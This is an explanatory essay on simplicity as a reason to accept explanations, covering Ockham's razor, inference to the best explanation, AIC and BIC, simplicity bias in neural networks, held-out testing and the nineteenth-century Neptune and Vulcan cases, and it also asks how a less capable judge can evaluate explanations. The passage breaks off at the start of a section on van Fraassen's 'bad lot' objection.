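# Simplicity as a reason to believe an explanation, and whether people can judge explanations from more capable systems

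## What makes an explanation simple, and what limits its judge

Ockham's razor is the principle that when two explanations fit the facts equally well, the simpler one is preferable. It is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham, who wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". Sober's encyclopedia article *Ockham's Razor* (2026) traces the idea back to Aristotle's dictum that nature does nothing in vain and forward to Isaac Newton, who defended his rules of parsimony by arguing that God had created the laws of nature. Many modern scientists accept the rule without this theological justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who would not take a principle seriously unless it was simple, but also the biologist Francis Crick, who called the razor "a very dangerous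 implement in biology".

Philosophers still disagree about whether simplicity is a sign of truth, an aid to prediction or a convenience for the judge. The disagreement matters in practice when an explanation comes from a person or machine that knows far more than its judge, because the judge may have little to go on except whether the explanation looks simple and plausible.

A householder wakes to find twelve bare patches in her lawn, with the clover bitten off and the soil dug up. Twelve wild rabbits could have done it. The pet rabbit and dog from next door could also have done it if they got through the fence, with the rabbit eating the clover and the dog digging. Both explanations account for everything she can see.

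Both stories are explanations, or accounts of why something is so. If she asks a gardener whether reseeding will be enough and he says no, his answer may be right, but it doesn't explain why. She can test a prediction, such as "There will be more patches by Friday", without knowing the reason for it. A mathematical proof establishes that a statement is true by steps that each follow from earlier ones, but a reader can check every step and still not see why the theorem holds.

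A claim does not explain the facts merely because they follow from it. The statement "there are twelve bare patches and the Moon is made of rock" implies that there are twelve bare patches, but it doesn't explain them. *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén, 2024) raises this difficulty for the hypothetico-deductive model, the view that a theory gains support whenever observers confirm a consequence deduced from it. On that view, finding twelve bare patches in the lawn would support the whole statement, including the part about the Moon.

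### Inference to the best explanation

The philosopher Gilbert Harman proposed a different rule in a short 1965 paper. In an inference to the best explanation, a person accepts a hypothesis because it would, if true, explain the evidence better than its rivals would. Harman mentioned simplicity, plausibility, breadth and freedom from ad hoc additions as features that make an explanation better, but declined to say more. Philosophers now call such features explanatory virtues. Because Harman's rule is comparative, applying it requires knowing what counts as a rival. In *Competition for Evidential Support*, Harman observed that competing hypotheses need not contradict each other. The wild rabbits and the neighbour's pets, for example, could visit the same lawn on the same night. Harman called the principles that determine when hypotheses compete obscure.

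Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, added two qualifications: a scientist can choose only among "the available competing explanations", and may reasonably choose none if even the best is poor. He also distinguished two senses of "best": the likeliest explanation is the most probably true, while the loveliest would give the most understanding if it were true. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely but gives almost no understanding. Lipton thought that the rule had to concern loveliness, because advice to infer the likeliest explanation is about as uninformative as saying that great chefs cook the tastiest meals. He claimed that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness.

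Lipton raised the obvious worry himself: "Why should we suppose that ours is the loveliest of all possible worlds?" He replied that any other method of induction would be equally hard to justify, which is fair but not very reassuring. Dellsén takes a further objection from the philosopher Katrina Elliott. Light reaches the Earth from very distant stars. One explanation is that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old and light travels at a constant speed; another is that the universe is under ten thousand years old and light used to travel much faster. Either explanation, if true, would make the starlight fully comprehensible. If loveliness is just the understanding that an explanation would bring, the two are equally lovely, and astronomers must have some other reason for choosing the first.

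### Kinds of simplicity

Simplicity looks like an easier virtue to pin down, because parts of it can be counted. The lawn shows how much depends on what one counts. (The twelve rabbits come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity*, which use them to separate the number of things from the number of kinds.)

| Measure | Twelve wild rabbits | Neighbour's rabbit and dog | Simpler |
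|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of animal | 1 | 2 | Wild rabbits |
| Individual animals | 12 | 2 | Neighbour's pets |
| Causal processes | 1 (rabbits feeding and scraping) | 2 (a rabbit feeding, a dog digging) | Wild rabbits |
| Adjustable parameters | 1 (how many rabbits) | 0 | Neighbour's pets |
| Description length, in English | Shorter | Longer | Wild rabbits |
| Cognitive ease | Varies with the person | Varies with the person | Varies |

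An adjustable parameter is a number that a hypothesis leaves open until we set it from the data. The householder says "twelve" because she counted twelve patches, and she would have said "twenty" if she had counted twenty. The number of pets next door, one rabbit and one dog, doesn't depend on how the lawn looks. Description length is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis in a given language, so it changes with the language. A family with a single word for the two pets could state the longer story in fewer bits than the shorter one.

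The first five rows measure structural simplicity, which someone can count in the explanation itself once the units are settled, though settling them can be difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* entry uses the example of psychological egoism, the theory that people ultimately want only their own good. Egoism requires fewer kinds of desire than a theory on which people have several ultimate desires, but it requires more beliefs about what leads to what, so which theory is simpler depends on whether one counts desires or beliefs.

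Cognitive ease, in the last row, is how easily a particular person can process an explanation. The mathematician Henri Poincaré suspected that this was all that many people meant by the word: "everyone calls simple what he finds easy to understand, according to his habits." Harman (1988), in *The Simplest Hypothesis*, turned the suspicion into a theory. Suppose that y is 2 when x is 1, 6 when x is 3, 8 when x is 4 and 18 when x is 9. The formula y = 2x fits. So does

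y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 9),

because the added product is zero at each of the four observed values. Elsewhere the formulas part company: at x = 7 one gives 14 and the other −130. Almost everyone would call y = 2x simpler, but a count of symbols cannot be the reason, since anyone can invent a one-character abbreviation for the longer formula. Harman's proposal was to measure the work a person must do to get from the hypothesis to the data that interest them. The long formula takes more work however one abbreviates it. The measure is personal, and it changes with training. Once a child knows the multiplication table by heart, hypotheses that involve multiplication become simpler for that child.

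These divergences also arise in science, where both sides of a debate about chimpanzees appeal to parsimony. In experiments that Sober describes, experimenters took food away if they saw or heard a chimpanzee reach for it, and the chimpanzees learned to reach in ways the experimenters could not see. Sceptics say the animals merely learned which behaviour works. Everyone already grants that chimpanzees can represent behaviour, so the sceptics see no need to add an ability to represent other minds. Defenders of mind reading answer that a single ability explains many experiments, while the sceptics need a new behavioural rule for each.

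### Reasons for preferring the simpler explanation

The boldest defence of Occam's razor is that simple theories are more probable. The philosopher Richard Swinburne treats this as a basic principle of reason that nothing deeper can justify. The statistician Harold Jeffreys gave each law a prior probability, meaning its probability before the evidence at hand is counted. He set this at 2⁻ᵏ, where k rises with the order and degree of the law's equation and the size of its coefficients. Karl Popper objected that this breaks the rules of probability. Every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term has the coefficient zero, so the claim that a law is a straight line entails that it belongs to the family of parabolas, and a claim can never be more probable than something it entails. Jeffreys's defenders can avoid this problem by excluding straight lines from the family of parabolas,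 but then the axioms of probability no longer determine which family is more probable.

The axioms of probability do settle the question in one case. "The neighbour's rabbit was on the lawn" is at least as probable as "the neighbour's rabbit and dog were on the lawn", because the shorter statement is true whenever the longer one is. Sober calls the corresponding rule a razor of silence, which justifies saying nothing about the dog. A razor of denial, which justifies saying "the rabbit came and the dog did not", needs evidence about dogs. Most scientific disputes resemble neither case, since each theory usually requires something that its rival does not.

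Popper preferred simple theories for nearly the opposite reason. They rule out more, so they run a greater risk of being wrong and are easier to test. Three observations can refute the claim that a relation is a straight line, but refuting the claim that it is a parabola takes at least four, because some parabola or line runs through any three points with different x-values. Popper considered the simpler hypothesis less probable and saw that as a reason to try it first.

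Others defend simplicity because it helps with accurate prediction. A model with fewer adjustable parameters will often predict new data better than one that fits the old data more closely, and the statistician Hirotugu Akaike supplied the mathematics for this in 1973. Kevin Kelly, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, offers a defence that assumes nothing about how simple the world is. Suppose the householder sets up a camera to learn how many kinds of animal visit the lawn, and every kind will appear eventually, though some may take years. If she believes only in the kinds she has already seen, she changes her mind once for each new arrival. If she guesses that there is a second kind after seeing only rabbits, it may stay away so long that she gives up the guess, and she then has to change her mind again if it appears. Starting simple therefore reduces the number of times she might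 have to change her mind in the worst case. Kelly's argument supports this as a way to reach the truth, but does not guarantee that the simple view she holds today is correct.

Finally, simple hypotheses are easier to use, and Harman thought this was a good enough reason to accept them. He denied that this was wishful thinking, since a person can prefer to use a hypothesis without wanting it to be true. His answer to whether simplicity also indicates truth was "That's what we do, and we have no reason to stop." That may satisfy someone choosing between formulas for her own use, but it is a weak reason to trust her sense of simplicity about a subject she barely knows, since Harman's own theory makes simplicity depend on her training.

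Sober rejects the search for a single justification. He argues that simplicity counts as evidence only given background assumptions about the subject, and that what makes parsimony reasonable in one field "may have nothing in common with why it matters in another". For example, how likely an explanation involving rabbits is depends on the habits of rabbits. If wild rabbits in the district feed in large groups, an explanation with twelve rabbits is hardly less likely than one with three. If there is no warren for miles, an explanation involving only rabbits gains no support from needing just one kind of animal.

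The history of geology fits this view well. As Dellsén recounts, scientists once ranked fixed continents above Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, partly because the geophysics they accepted ruled out movement as fast as Wegener required. They reversed the ranking in the late 1950s, once that geophysics had been overturned. Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, applied the point to philosophy. He examined four accounts of why parsimony works in empirical science and found that none extended naturally to two well-known philosophical arguments from parsimony, one for the view that everything is physical and one for the view that there are no abstract objects.

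### Comparing explanations with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows where a preference for simplicity could enter a calculation. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence E, the odds form is

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)].

The odds of H₁ against H₂ after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is under H₁ than under H₂. Dellsén borrows an example from the philosopher Samir Okasha, in which a doctor must decide whether a child has torn a ligament or pulled a muscle. Suppose, with invented figures, that torn ligaments are three times as common as pulled muscles in children of this age, and that the symptoms appear in 80 per cent of torn ligaments and 20 per cent of pulled muscles. The odds in favour of a torn ligament are then 3 × 4, or 12 to 1. If simplicity is a sign of truth in Jeffreys's sense, it belongs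 in the odds before the evidence, which are 3 to 1 here.

Odds of 12 to 1 in favour of a torn ligament do not necessarily make it probable. If a torn ligament and a pulled muscle are the only possibilities, the probability of a torn ligament is 12/13, about 92 per cent. But the odds are the same if the torn ligament has a probability of 12 per cent, the pulled muscle has 1 per cent, and the remaining 87 per cent belongs to a condition the doctor has not considered. To turn the odds into a probability, she would need to know how well every possible hypothesis predicts the symptoms, including hypotheses nobody has formulated. Dellsén points out that the virtues of the explanations she has are little help with this, and concludes that inference to the best explanation, in its usual form, supports only comparisons. A comparison is often enough for the doctor to choose the next test.

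### Three limits on a judge

The doctor lacks the right hypothesis, which is one of three problems that can face an evaluator, the person or system that must decide whether to accept an explanation. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made this the standard objection to inference to the best explanation, since the winner may be only "the best of a bad lot". In Dellsén's example, Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each defended a mechanism for heredity in the nineteenth century. All three were wrong, and the chromosome theory did not appear until the early twentieth. Until then it was an unconceived alternative, a hypothesis that would have explained the evidence well but that nobody had thought of. Even a careful ranking of the three existing theories could not have produced it.

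An evaluator may also lack the concepts that an explanation requires. In *Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be*, Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues asked 297 online workers to read stories about scientific accounts of topics such as the origin of life, and to rate from −3 to +3 whether each account was an explanation. Participants with little scientific training gave an average of 1.31 to an account of a possible mechanism that specialists in the story could understand. The average fell to 0.35 when only beings with better memory and attention could follow the account, and to −0.24 when following it required thinking in extra dimensions. Among participants with five or more college science courses, the averages fell in the same order, but the differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The ratings suggest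 that many people would not call a correct account an explanation if they could not understand it, but they do not measure whether people can tell a true explanation from a false one.

Even an evaluator who has the right hypotheses and all the concepts may lack the time or skill to check an explanation. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that Harman's longer formula gives −130 at x = 7. A derivation with a million such steps requires no new ideas, but no one could work through it by hand in an afternoon.

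An independent check helps in all three cases, meaning a test whose result does not depend on how simple or plausible the evaluator finds the explanation. Lipton describes how Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician, tried to explain why childbed fever struck almost entirely in one of his hospital's two maternity wards. Semmelweis considered overcrowding, poor diet and rough treatment, among other causes, before concluding that medical students were carrying infection to that ward from the autopsy room. He had them disinfect their hands, and women in the ward stopped contracting the fever.

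The need for such checks grows with the gap in ability between the source of an explanation and its judge. A superior system here means one that is much better than the evaluator at the task from which the explanation comes, though not necessarily at anything else. A pocket calculator is superior to nearly everyone at long division, and a pest controller is superior to the householder at diagnosing lawn problems. If he blames an insect larva that she has never heard of, she gains a new hypothesis, but she must judge it with the same knowledge of insects and the same free hour that she had when choosing between rabbits and a dog.

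## Fitting a curve: when fewer parameters predict better

Curve fitting means looking for a formula that relates two measured quantities. Simplicity is unusually easy to measure here, because we can count a formula's adjustable parameters. We can also test whether the simpler formula predicts new measurements better.

Suppose a spring stretches exactly 2 centimetres for each kilogram it carries, and a student's readings are always 1 centimetre too high or too low. With weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 kilograms, she records 3, 3, 7 and 7 centimetres. She fits the straight line with the smallest squared error, which is the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the readings. That line is y = 1.6x + 1, and its squared error is 3.2. A cubic curve has four adjustable coefficients, enough to pass through all four readings, so its squared error is zero.

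She then measures the same weights again and records 1, 5, 7 and 7 centimetres. On these new readings, the old line has a squared error of 4.8 and the old cubic has 8. The cubic does worse because it fitted the measurement errors in the first readings as closely as the spring's actual stretch, and the new readings contain different errors. Statisticians call this overfitting. The cubic does even worse outside the measured range. At 5 kilograms the spring stretches 10 centimetres. The line predicts 9, while the cubic predicts −5, which would mean the extra weight had made the spring shorter.

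If the random errors have variance σ², each unnecessary coefficient lowers the squared error on the old sample by σ² on average. It raises the squared error on a new sample at the same weights by the same average amount.

A formula can also have too few parameters. If the spring stiffens under heavy loads, no straight line will capture this, however many readings the student takes. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from neuroscience, where analysts who use overly simple models can mistake slow changes in brain activity across space and time for oscillations.

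### The Akaike and Bayesian criteria

The student discovered the overfitting because she had a second set of readings. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) estimates its size from the first set alone. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which the statistician Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, looks similar:

AIC = 2k − 2 log L

BIC = k log n − 2 log L

Both criteria score a family of curves, such as all straight lines, and a lower score is better. Here k is the number of parameters estimated from the data, n is the number of data points, and log is the natural logarithm. L is the maximised likelihood, which is the probability (or probability density) of the observed data under the best-fitting member of the family.

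AIC estimates how well that best-fitting member will predict a new sample from the same source. On average, log L overestimates this because it is calculated from the same data used to set the parameters. Akaike showed that in large samples the excess averages about k, so log L − k is a less biased estimate. Multiplying it by −2 gives AIC.

BIC instead approximates −2 times the logarithm of the average probability that a family gives to the data, taken over all the values its parameters might have had. A flexible family usually has a lower average because it spreads its probability over many possible data sets. If two families were equally probable beforehand and their BIC scores differ by d, the odds in favour of the lower-scoring one are roughly e^(d/2) to 1.

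Suppose there are 100 points with Gaussian (bell-curve) errors. Then −2 log L equals n log(RSS/n) plus a constant that is the same for every family, where RSS is the squared error left after fitting. A straight line has k = 3, for its slope, intercept and error variance. A fifth-degree curve has k = 7, for its six coefficients and error variance. The table gives the scores if the line leaves a squared error of 200 and the curve leaves either 190 or 180.

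| Family | k | RSS | n log(RSS/n) | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 200 | 69.3 | 69.3 + 6 = 75.3 | 69.3 + 13.8 = 83.1 |
| Fifth-degree curve | 7 | 190 | 64.2 | 64.2 + 14 = 78.2 | 64.2 + 32.2 = 96.4 |
| Fifth-degree curve | 7 | 180 | 58.8 | 58.8 + 14 = 72.8 | 58.8 + 32.2 = 91.0 |

With a squared error of 190, the curve scores worse than the line on both criteria. The error variance is about 2, so four useless coefficients would lower the squared error by about 8, and an improvement of 10 is close to what noise alone would produce. With a squared error of 180, the curve has a better AIC than the line (72.8 against 75.3) but a worse BIC (91.0 against 83.1).

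The criteria disagree because each extra parameter adds 2 to AIC but log n to BIC, which is about 4.6 when n is 100. The curve has the lower AIC once its squared error falls below about 185, but the lower BIC only below about 166. The criteria also serve different purposes. Reducing the squared error by 20 is enough to suggest that the fitted curve will predict the next sample a little better, but it is weak evidence that the relation really is a fifth-degree curve. The BIC scores correspond to odds of roughly 50 to 1 in favour of the line.

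If the true relation were a straight line, AIC would still select the fifth-degree curve in about one in ten samples of 100 points, and BIC would do so in fewer than one in 500. But BIC is more likely than AIC to miss a slight bend in the true relation.

### Forster and Sober's argument

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought Akaike's result into philosophy in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (1994). The philosopher John Norton writes in his chapter *Simplicity in Model Selection* that their paper came as a revelation, because philosophers had treated simplicity as an obscure notion that took great insight to apply, while statisticians were applying it by formula.

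The traditional view was that data alone cannot determine what form a curve should take, because infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, so scientists have to bring in simplicity, a background theory or prior probabilities. Forster and Sober replied that data can guide the choice if the aim is predictive accuracy, meaning a good average fit to new data from the same source. Scientists can use Akaike's theorem to estimate that accuracy from existing data, and the estimate depends partly on the number of parameters. This reason for preferring fewer parameters doesn't assume that nature is simple. Measurements contain errors, and each parameter fitted to them picks up some of the error.

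They argued that the same reasoning helps explain why scientists value unified theories and distrust ad hoc additions. Suppose someone tests twenty springs from one box. One theory gives all of them the same stiffness, and another gives each spring its own. The unified theory has 19 fewer parameters, so the other theory has a lower AIC only if its log L is more than 19 higher. An ad hoc addition that makes a theory fit one anomalous reading also adds a parameter, so it lowers the AIC only if it raises log L by more than 1.

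This improves on calling simplicity a basic principle of reason, because anyone can check the result by simulating data. But it has four limits.

AIC is a guide to prediction only if the new data come from the same source as the old. If the student has only tested weights up to 4 kilograms, she can use a low AIC to judge predictions at those weights, but not at 40 kilograms, where the spring may snap. Dubova and colleagues note that many models in psychology and the social sciences leave out details of population, time and place that affect the results. A model with a good score on students in one city may therefore predict badly elsewhere. Assuming that the source stays the same is weaker than assuming that nature is simple, but it is still an assumption about the world.

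The number of parameters also depends on how someone groups the curves into families. The fifth-degree curve that left a squared error of 190 can be treated as a family with one member, with its six coefficients fixed at their fitted values. Only the error variance is then left to adjust, so k = 1 and AIC is 64.2 + 2 = 66.2, well below the line's 75.3. The same can be done with any curve, including one that passes through nearly every point. Scientists can prevent this by fixing the families before they look at the data, which they must do anyway because Akaike's correction makes no allowance for a search through families. But they still need something other than AIC to decide which families to consider.

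Even with honest grouping, the number of parameters can be a poor measure of flexibility. The family y = sin(ax) has one parameter, yet with a large enough value of a, the curve can pass close to any number of suitably spaced points with heights between −1 and 1. Dubova and colleagues therefore separate parsimony by components (having few causes, variables or mechanisms) from parsimony by constraints (being able to fit few patterns of data). Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and matter, has many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is complex in the first sense and simple in the second. The argument from prediction supports parsimony by constraints but gives no general reason to prefer fewer causes.

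Finally, the family that predicts best may be false. Suppose the true relation has a slight bend, and ignoring it adds 5 to the total squared error over 100 points. If the error variance is 2, estimating four extra coefficients to fit a curve adds about 8, so a straight line predicts better on average even though the relation is curved. With 1,000 points spread over the same range, ignoring the bend adds 50 and estimating the coefficients still adds about 8, so the curve predicts better. The spring is the same in both cases, but the family with the best AIC score can change with the amount of data, so having the best score does not show that a family is true.

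### Short rules and few rules

Another measure of simplicity is description length. In 1987 the computer scientists Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth proved that, under certain conditions, finding a short rule is enough to predict well. In their theory, Occam learning, a program reads labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, and produces a rule that agrees with the labels and is much shorter than the list of examples.

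In the proof, a rule is bad if it mislabels more than 10 per cent of emails. A bad rule has less than a 0.9 chance of fitting one random example, and less than a 0.9ᵐ chance of fitting m independent ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules of 100 bits, so the chance that at least one bad rule fits every example is less than 2¹⁰⁰ × 0.9ᵐ. With 702 examples, this is under 1 per cent. Before seeing the examples, the user can therefore be at least 99 per cent confident that the program will not give her a bad 100-bit rule that fits all 702. Rules of 1,000 bits would require 6,623 examples for the same guarantee.

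The proof doesn't assume that the true rule is short. Shortness matters only because there are few short rules. The same guarantee would hold for any other list of 2¹⁰⁰ rules fixed before anyone saw the examples, even if each rule took a million bits to write out. A person impressed by a short rule should therefore ask how many rules of that kind were available, and whether anyone changed the language after seeing the data to make this one short.

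### Neural networks with more parameters than data

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training sets them by gradually reducing the network's errors on known examples. Modern networks often have far more weights than examples, so by the reasoning so far they should overfit badly.

AIC works badly for large neural networks, as an example shows. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. Suppose a network with a million weights labels all the training photographs correctly and with full confidence. Then −2 log L is zero, and its AIC is twice the number of weights, or 2,000,000. Guessing at random among the ten classes requires no parameters and has an AIC of 2 × 50,000 × log 10, or about 230,000. A lower AIC is better, so guessing ranks far above the network. This calculation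 misuses AIC, whose derivation assumes many data points for each parameter. Because that assumption fails here, AIC also gives no reason to prefer small networks.

But neural networks with more parameters can predict better. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports a search in which the network that best predicted new cases had around 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one able to fit the data. The paper conjectures that a standard approximation used to derive BIC and other Bayesian penalties for complexity may fail for neural networks.

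As a model gets larger, its error on new data often falls, then rises as the model overfits, then falls again once the model is large enough to fit the training data perfectly. This pattern is called double descent. Wilson (2025) notes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that it became famous in 2019, but that physicists and computer scientists had described it at least thirty years earlier, and that simple linear models show it too.

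The four spring readings help explain the second fall. Only one cubic passes through all four, so a student who insists on a perfect fit has to accept it, even though it swings wildly. Infinitely many tenth-degree curves pass through the same points, so she can choose among them. If her fitting method produces a smooth one, the extra parameters have helped. For neural networks, the question is then why training tends to produce functions that predict well, when so many others fit the training data equally well.

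Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied this using Boolean functions of seven inputs, a system small enough for detailed calculation. Each function assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible strings of seven binary digits. The team trained networks with well over 10,000 weights on the correct answers for 64 strings and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions agree with all the training answers. For each unseen string, half of these functions give 0 and half give 1, so one picked at random would do no better than chance on the test.

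Before any training, the team set the network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed. Each function with a short description came up far more often than each function with a long one. A function's probability fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its description length, estimated with a method similar to file compression. But the number of functions with description length K grows as 2ᴷ, so the two effects nearly cancel, and the network was about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. If every function were equally likely, almost every result would be complex.

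Most persuasively, the team could weaken this preference by drawing the starting weights from a wider range, which made complex functions more common. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but the complex ones were so numerous that trained networks usually ended up with functions more complex than the correct one. These networks predicted much worse than the original ones when the correct function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complex. The team's 2023 preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, had reported a similar pattern for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, although those systems were too large for the full calculation.

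Wilson makes a more general case with polynomials. He adds a penalty to the squared error. The penalty multiplies the square of each coefficient by γʲ, where j is the power of x it belongs to and γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, the squared coefficient of x is multiplied by 2 and that of x¹⁰ by 1,024. The curve can still use high powers, but only where they greatly improve the fit. In his tests on data from three functions, a fifteenth-degree polynomial with this penalty predicted at least as well as both a plain fifteenth-degree polynomial and a second-degree one, whatever the amount of data. He concludes that counting parameters is a poor way to measure complexity.

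He also gives a guarantee that resembles the one from Occam learning and allows for some mistakes in training. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(log(1/P) + log(1/δ)) / 2n],

where n is the number of training examples and P is the weight that someone gave to the rule before seeing them. Shorter rules get more weight. For a network that compresses to 1,000 bits, log(1/P) is at most about 707. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the true error is then at most 8.4 percentage points above the training error, however many weights the network had before compression. For a real network with millions of weights, Wilson cites a guarantee that its error on CIFAR-10 is at most 16.6 per cent.

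The reply to this challenge is that large networks are simple in the sense that the functions they learn have short descriptions. This is a kind of structural simplicity, but it has little to do with cognitive ease, since nobody can read a compressed network and see how it recognises a cat.

### Objections to the reply

The mainstream view that Wilson opposes goes back to a 2016 paper by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, who trained networks on photographs with random labels. The networks learned the labels perfectly, though the labels had no pattern, and networks of the same design predicted well when the labels were real. Zhang's group concluded that nobody had found a formal sense in which such models are simple, and repeated this in 2021. Wilson answers that compressibility is such a sense, because a network that has memorised random labels cannot be compressed much and so gets no useful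 guarantee of predicting well. This answers the objection as stated but does not explain why training finds compressible functions, and Wilson calls larger networks' stronger bias toward them "a fascinating open question".

Mingard and colleagues are more cautious and say there is still no consensus on why networks predict so well. In their 2023 preprint, they describe a bias toward simple functions as one of many biases that networks probably have, and warn that too strong a bias would prevent networks from learning complex functions.

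A deeper objection is that a preference for simple functions helps only if the functions to be learned are simple. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, restates a basic lesson of machine learning, that every learning method relies on restrictive assumptions and so succeeds in some circumstances and fails in others. He says that Mingard and colleagues and Wilson both appeal to Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives shorter computer programs more weight, and he disputes that this prior provides a foundation for Occam's razor. Mingard and colleagues accept the basic lesson, noting that their strongly biased network, their weakly biased one and random choice would all do equally badly when averaged over every possible Boolean function. The success of networks on photographs therefore partly reflects how well photographs suit the networks' bias toward simple functions.

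This partly undoes an apparent gain from Forster and Sober, who argued for fewer parameters without assuming that the world is simple. The argument that defends large networks does need that assumption, or at least the assumption that the problems people care about have compressible answers.

### Testing on held-out data

Someone who wants to know whether a particular model predicts well can avoid most of this dispute by testing it on held-out data, which are cases she set aside before fitting. She compares the model's predictions with the known answers for those cases. The student's second set of spring readings served the same purpose.

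The reliability of the test depends on the number of held-out cases. With 10,000 cases chosen at random, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the measured error rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true one. The calculation does not use k or the description length, so it applies equally to a straight line and a network with a billion weights. The tester does not have to understand the model or find it plausible, so held-out data provide an independent check even when the model comes from a system far more capable than she is, provided she has the right answers for the held-out cases.

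She can spoil the check by using it too often. Suppose a team builds 1,000 models that each have a true error rate of 20 per cent and make their mistakes independently. If the team tests them all on the same 10,000 held-out cases and reports only the lowest error rate, that figure will typically be about 18.7 per cent. The team has overfitted the held-out data by choosing the model that scored best on it, and needs fresh cases to estimate that model's true error rate.

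Held-out cases also usually come from the same collection as the training cases, so they share its peculiarities. If every photograph of a cow in the collection shows grass, a network that detects grass will pass the test but fail on a cow at the beach. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that such shortcuts should make people suspicious of simple solutions to problems that engineers have struggled with for decades. Its method assumes that if a very small network does well on a supposedly hard task, the data probably contain a shortcut. Photographs from another source make a better test than held-out ones from the same collection, but someone has to collect them.

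Even a perfect score on such a test supports only the model's predictions. If a network also produced an explanation of why springs stretch in proportion to the load, the held-out readings would test that explanation only where its predictions differed from those of rival explanations.

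## Neptune, Vulcan and Mercury: choosing among the explanations one has thought of

Twice in the nineteenth century, astronomers had to choose between explanations that fitted a planet's past motion but predicted different telescope observations. Both times, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was affecting the motion. His reasoning was almost the same in both cases, but he was right about Uranus in 1846 and wrong about Mercury in 1859.

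### Two unseen planets

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Forty years later the French astronomer Alexis Bouvard published tables of its future positions, and the planet soon began to stray from them. Perhaps a thin gas was slowing it down, an undiscovered moon was tugging at it, or a comet had struck it. George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, suspected that Newton's inverse-square law, by which gravity falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, might not hold exactly so far from the Sun. Bouvard suspected another planet.

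A new planet was easy to accept because it required one more object of a familiar kind and left Newton's law unchanged. Le Verrier calculated the planet's position from the irregularities and published it on 1 June 1846, followed by an orbit and mass on 31 August. On the night of 23 September, Johann Galle found Neptune from the Berlin Observatory, within one degree of the predicted place. Le Verrier's orbit was less accurate. He had put the planet about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and the true figure is about 30.

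The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was smaller. The orbit is an ellipse, and its perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) gives the total advance, as seen from the Earth, as 5,599 arcseconds a century. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. A slow wobble of the Earth's axis accounts for about 5,025 arcseconds of the advance, and the pull of the other planets accounts for 531. The remaining 43 would take more than eight thousand years to add up to one degree. In 1859 Le Verrier estimated this excess at 38 arcseconds, and in 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb raised the estimate to 43.

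Le Verrier proposed a planet, or a group of small bodies, between Mercury and the Sun. A country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault then wrote to say he had seen a small dark object cross the Sun on 26 March 1859. Le Verrier visited him that December, announced the discovery on 2 January 1860 and named the planet Vulcan. By Le Verrier's own estimate, Lescarbault's object had about one-seventeenth of Mercury's mass, far too little to cause the excess, so other bodies would have been needed as well. Astronomers searched for decades and several reported sightings, but nobody could confirm one.

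Vulcan had rivals, and every one of them had at least one quantity that an astronomer could set to match the excess.

| Proposal | What could be adjusted | How it looked at the time | What counted against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planet inside Mercury's orbit | Its mass and orbit | Familiar, and Neptune was a recent success | No confirmed sighting |
| A ring of matter around the Sun | Its mass and distance | Plausible, since astronomers had been finding asteroids since 1801 | Too little matter near the Sun |
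| A slightly flattened Sun | The amount of flattening | Plausible, since the Sun rotates | Nineteenth-century instruments would have detected the bulge |
| A change to the inverse-square law | The exponent | Short to state, but arbitrary | Motions elsewhere, including the Moon's |

Newcomb suggested the change of exponent in 1895. The exponent would have to be about 2.00000016 instead of 2 to produce 43 arcseconds a century. Such a change turns every orbit by the same small angle per revolution. The Moon orbits the Earth more than three times as often as Mercury orbits the Sun, so its orbit would turn by an extra 140 arcseconds a century. Observations ruled this out.

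Albert Einstein completed his general theory of relativity in November 1915. The theory, which was unlike any explanation the astronomers had listed, describes gravity as a curvature of space and time. It implies that, even without unseen matter, Mercury's perihelion should advance by 42.98 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts.

### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen presented his "bad lot" objection to inference to the best explanation in his 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*. It applies to Mercury in 1860 as follows.

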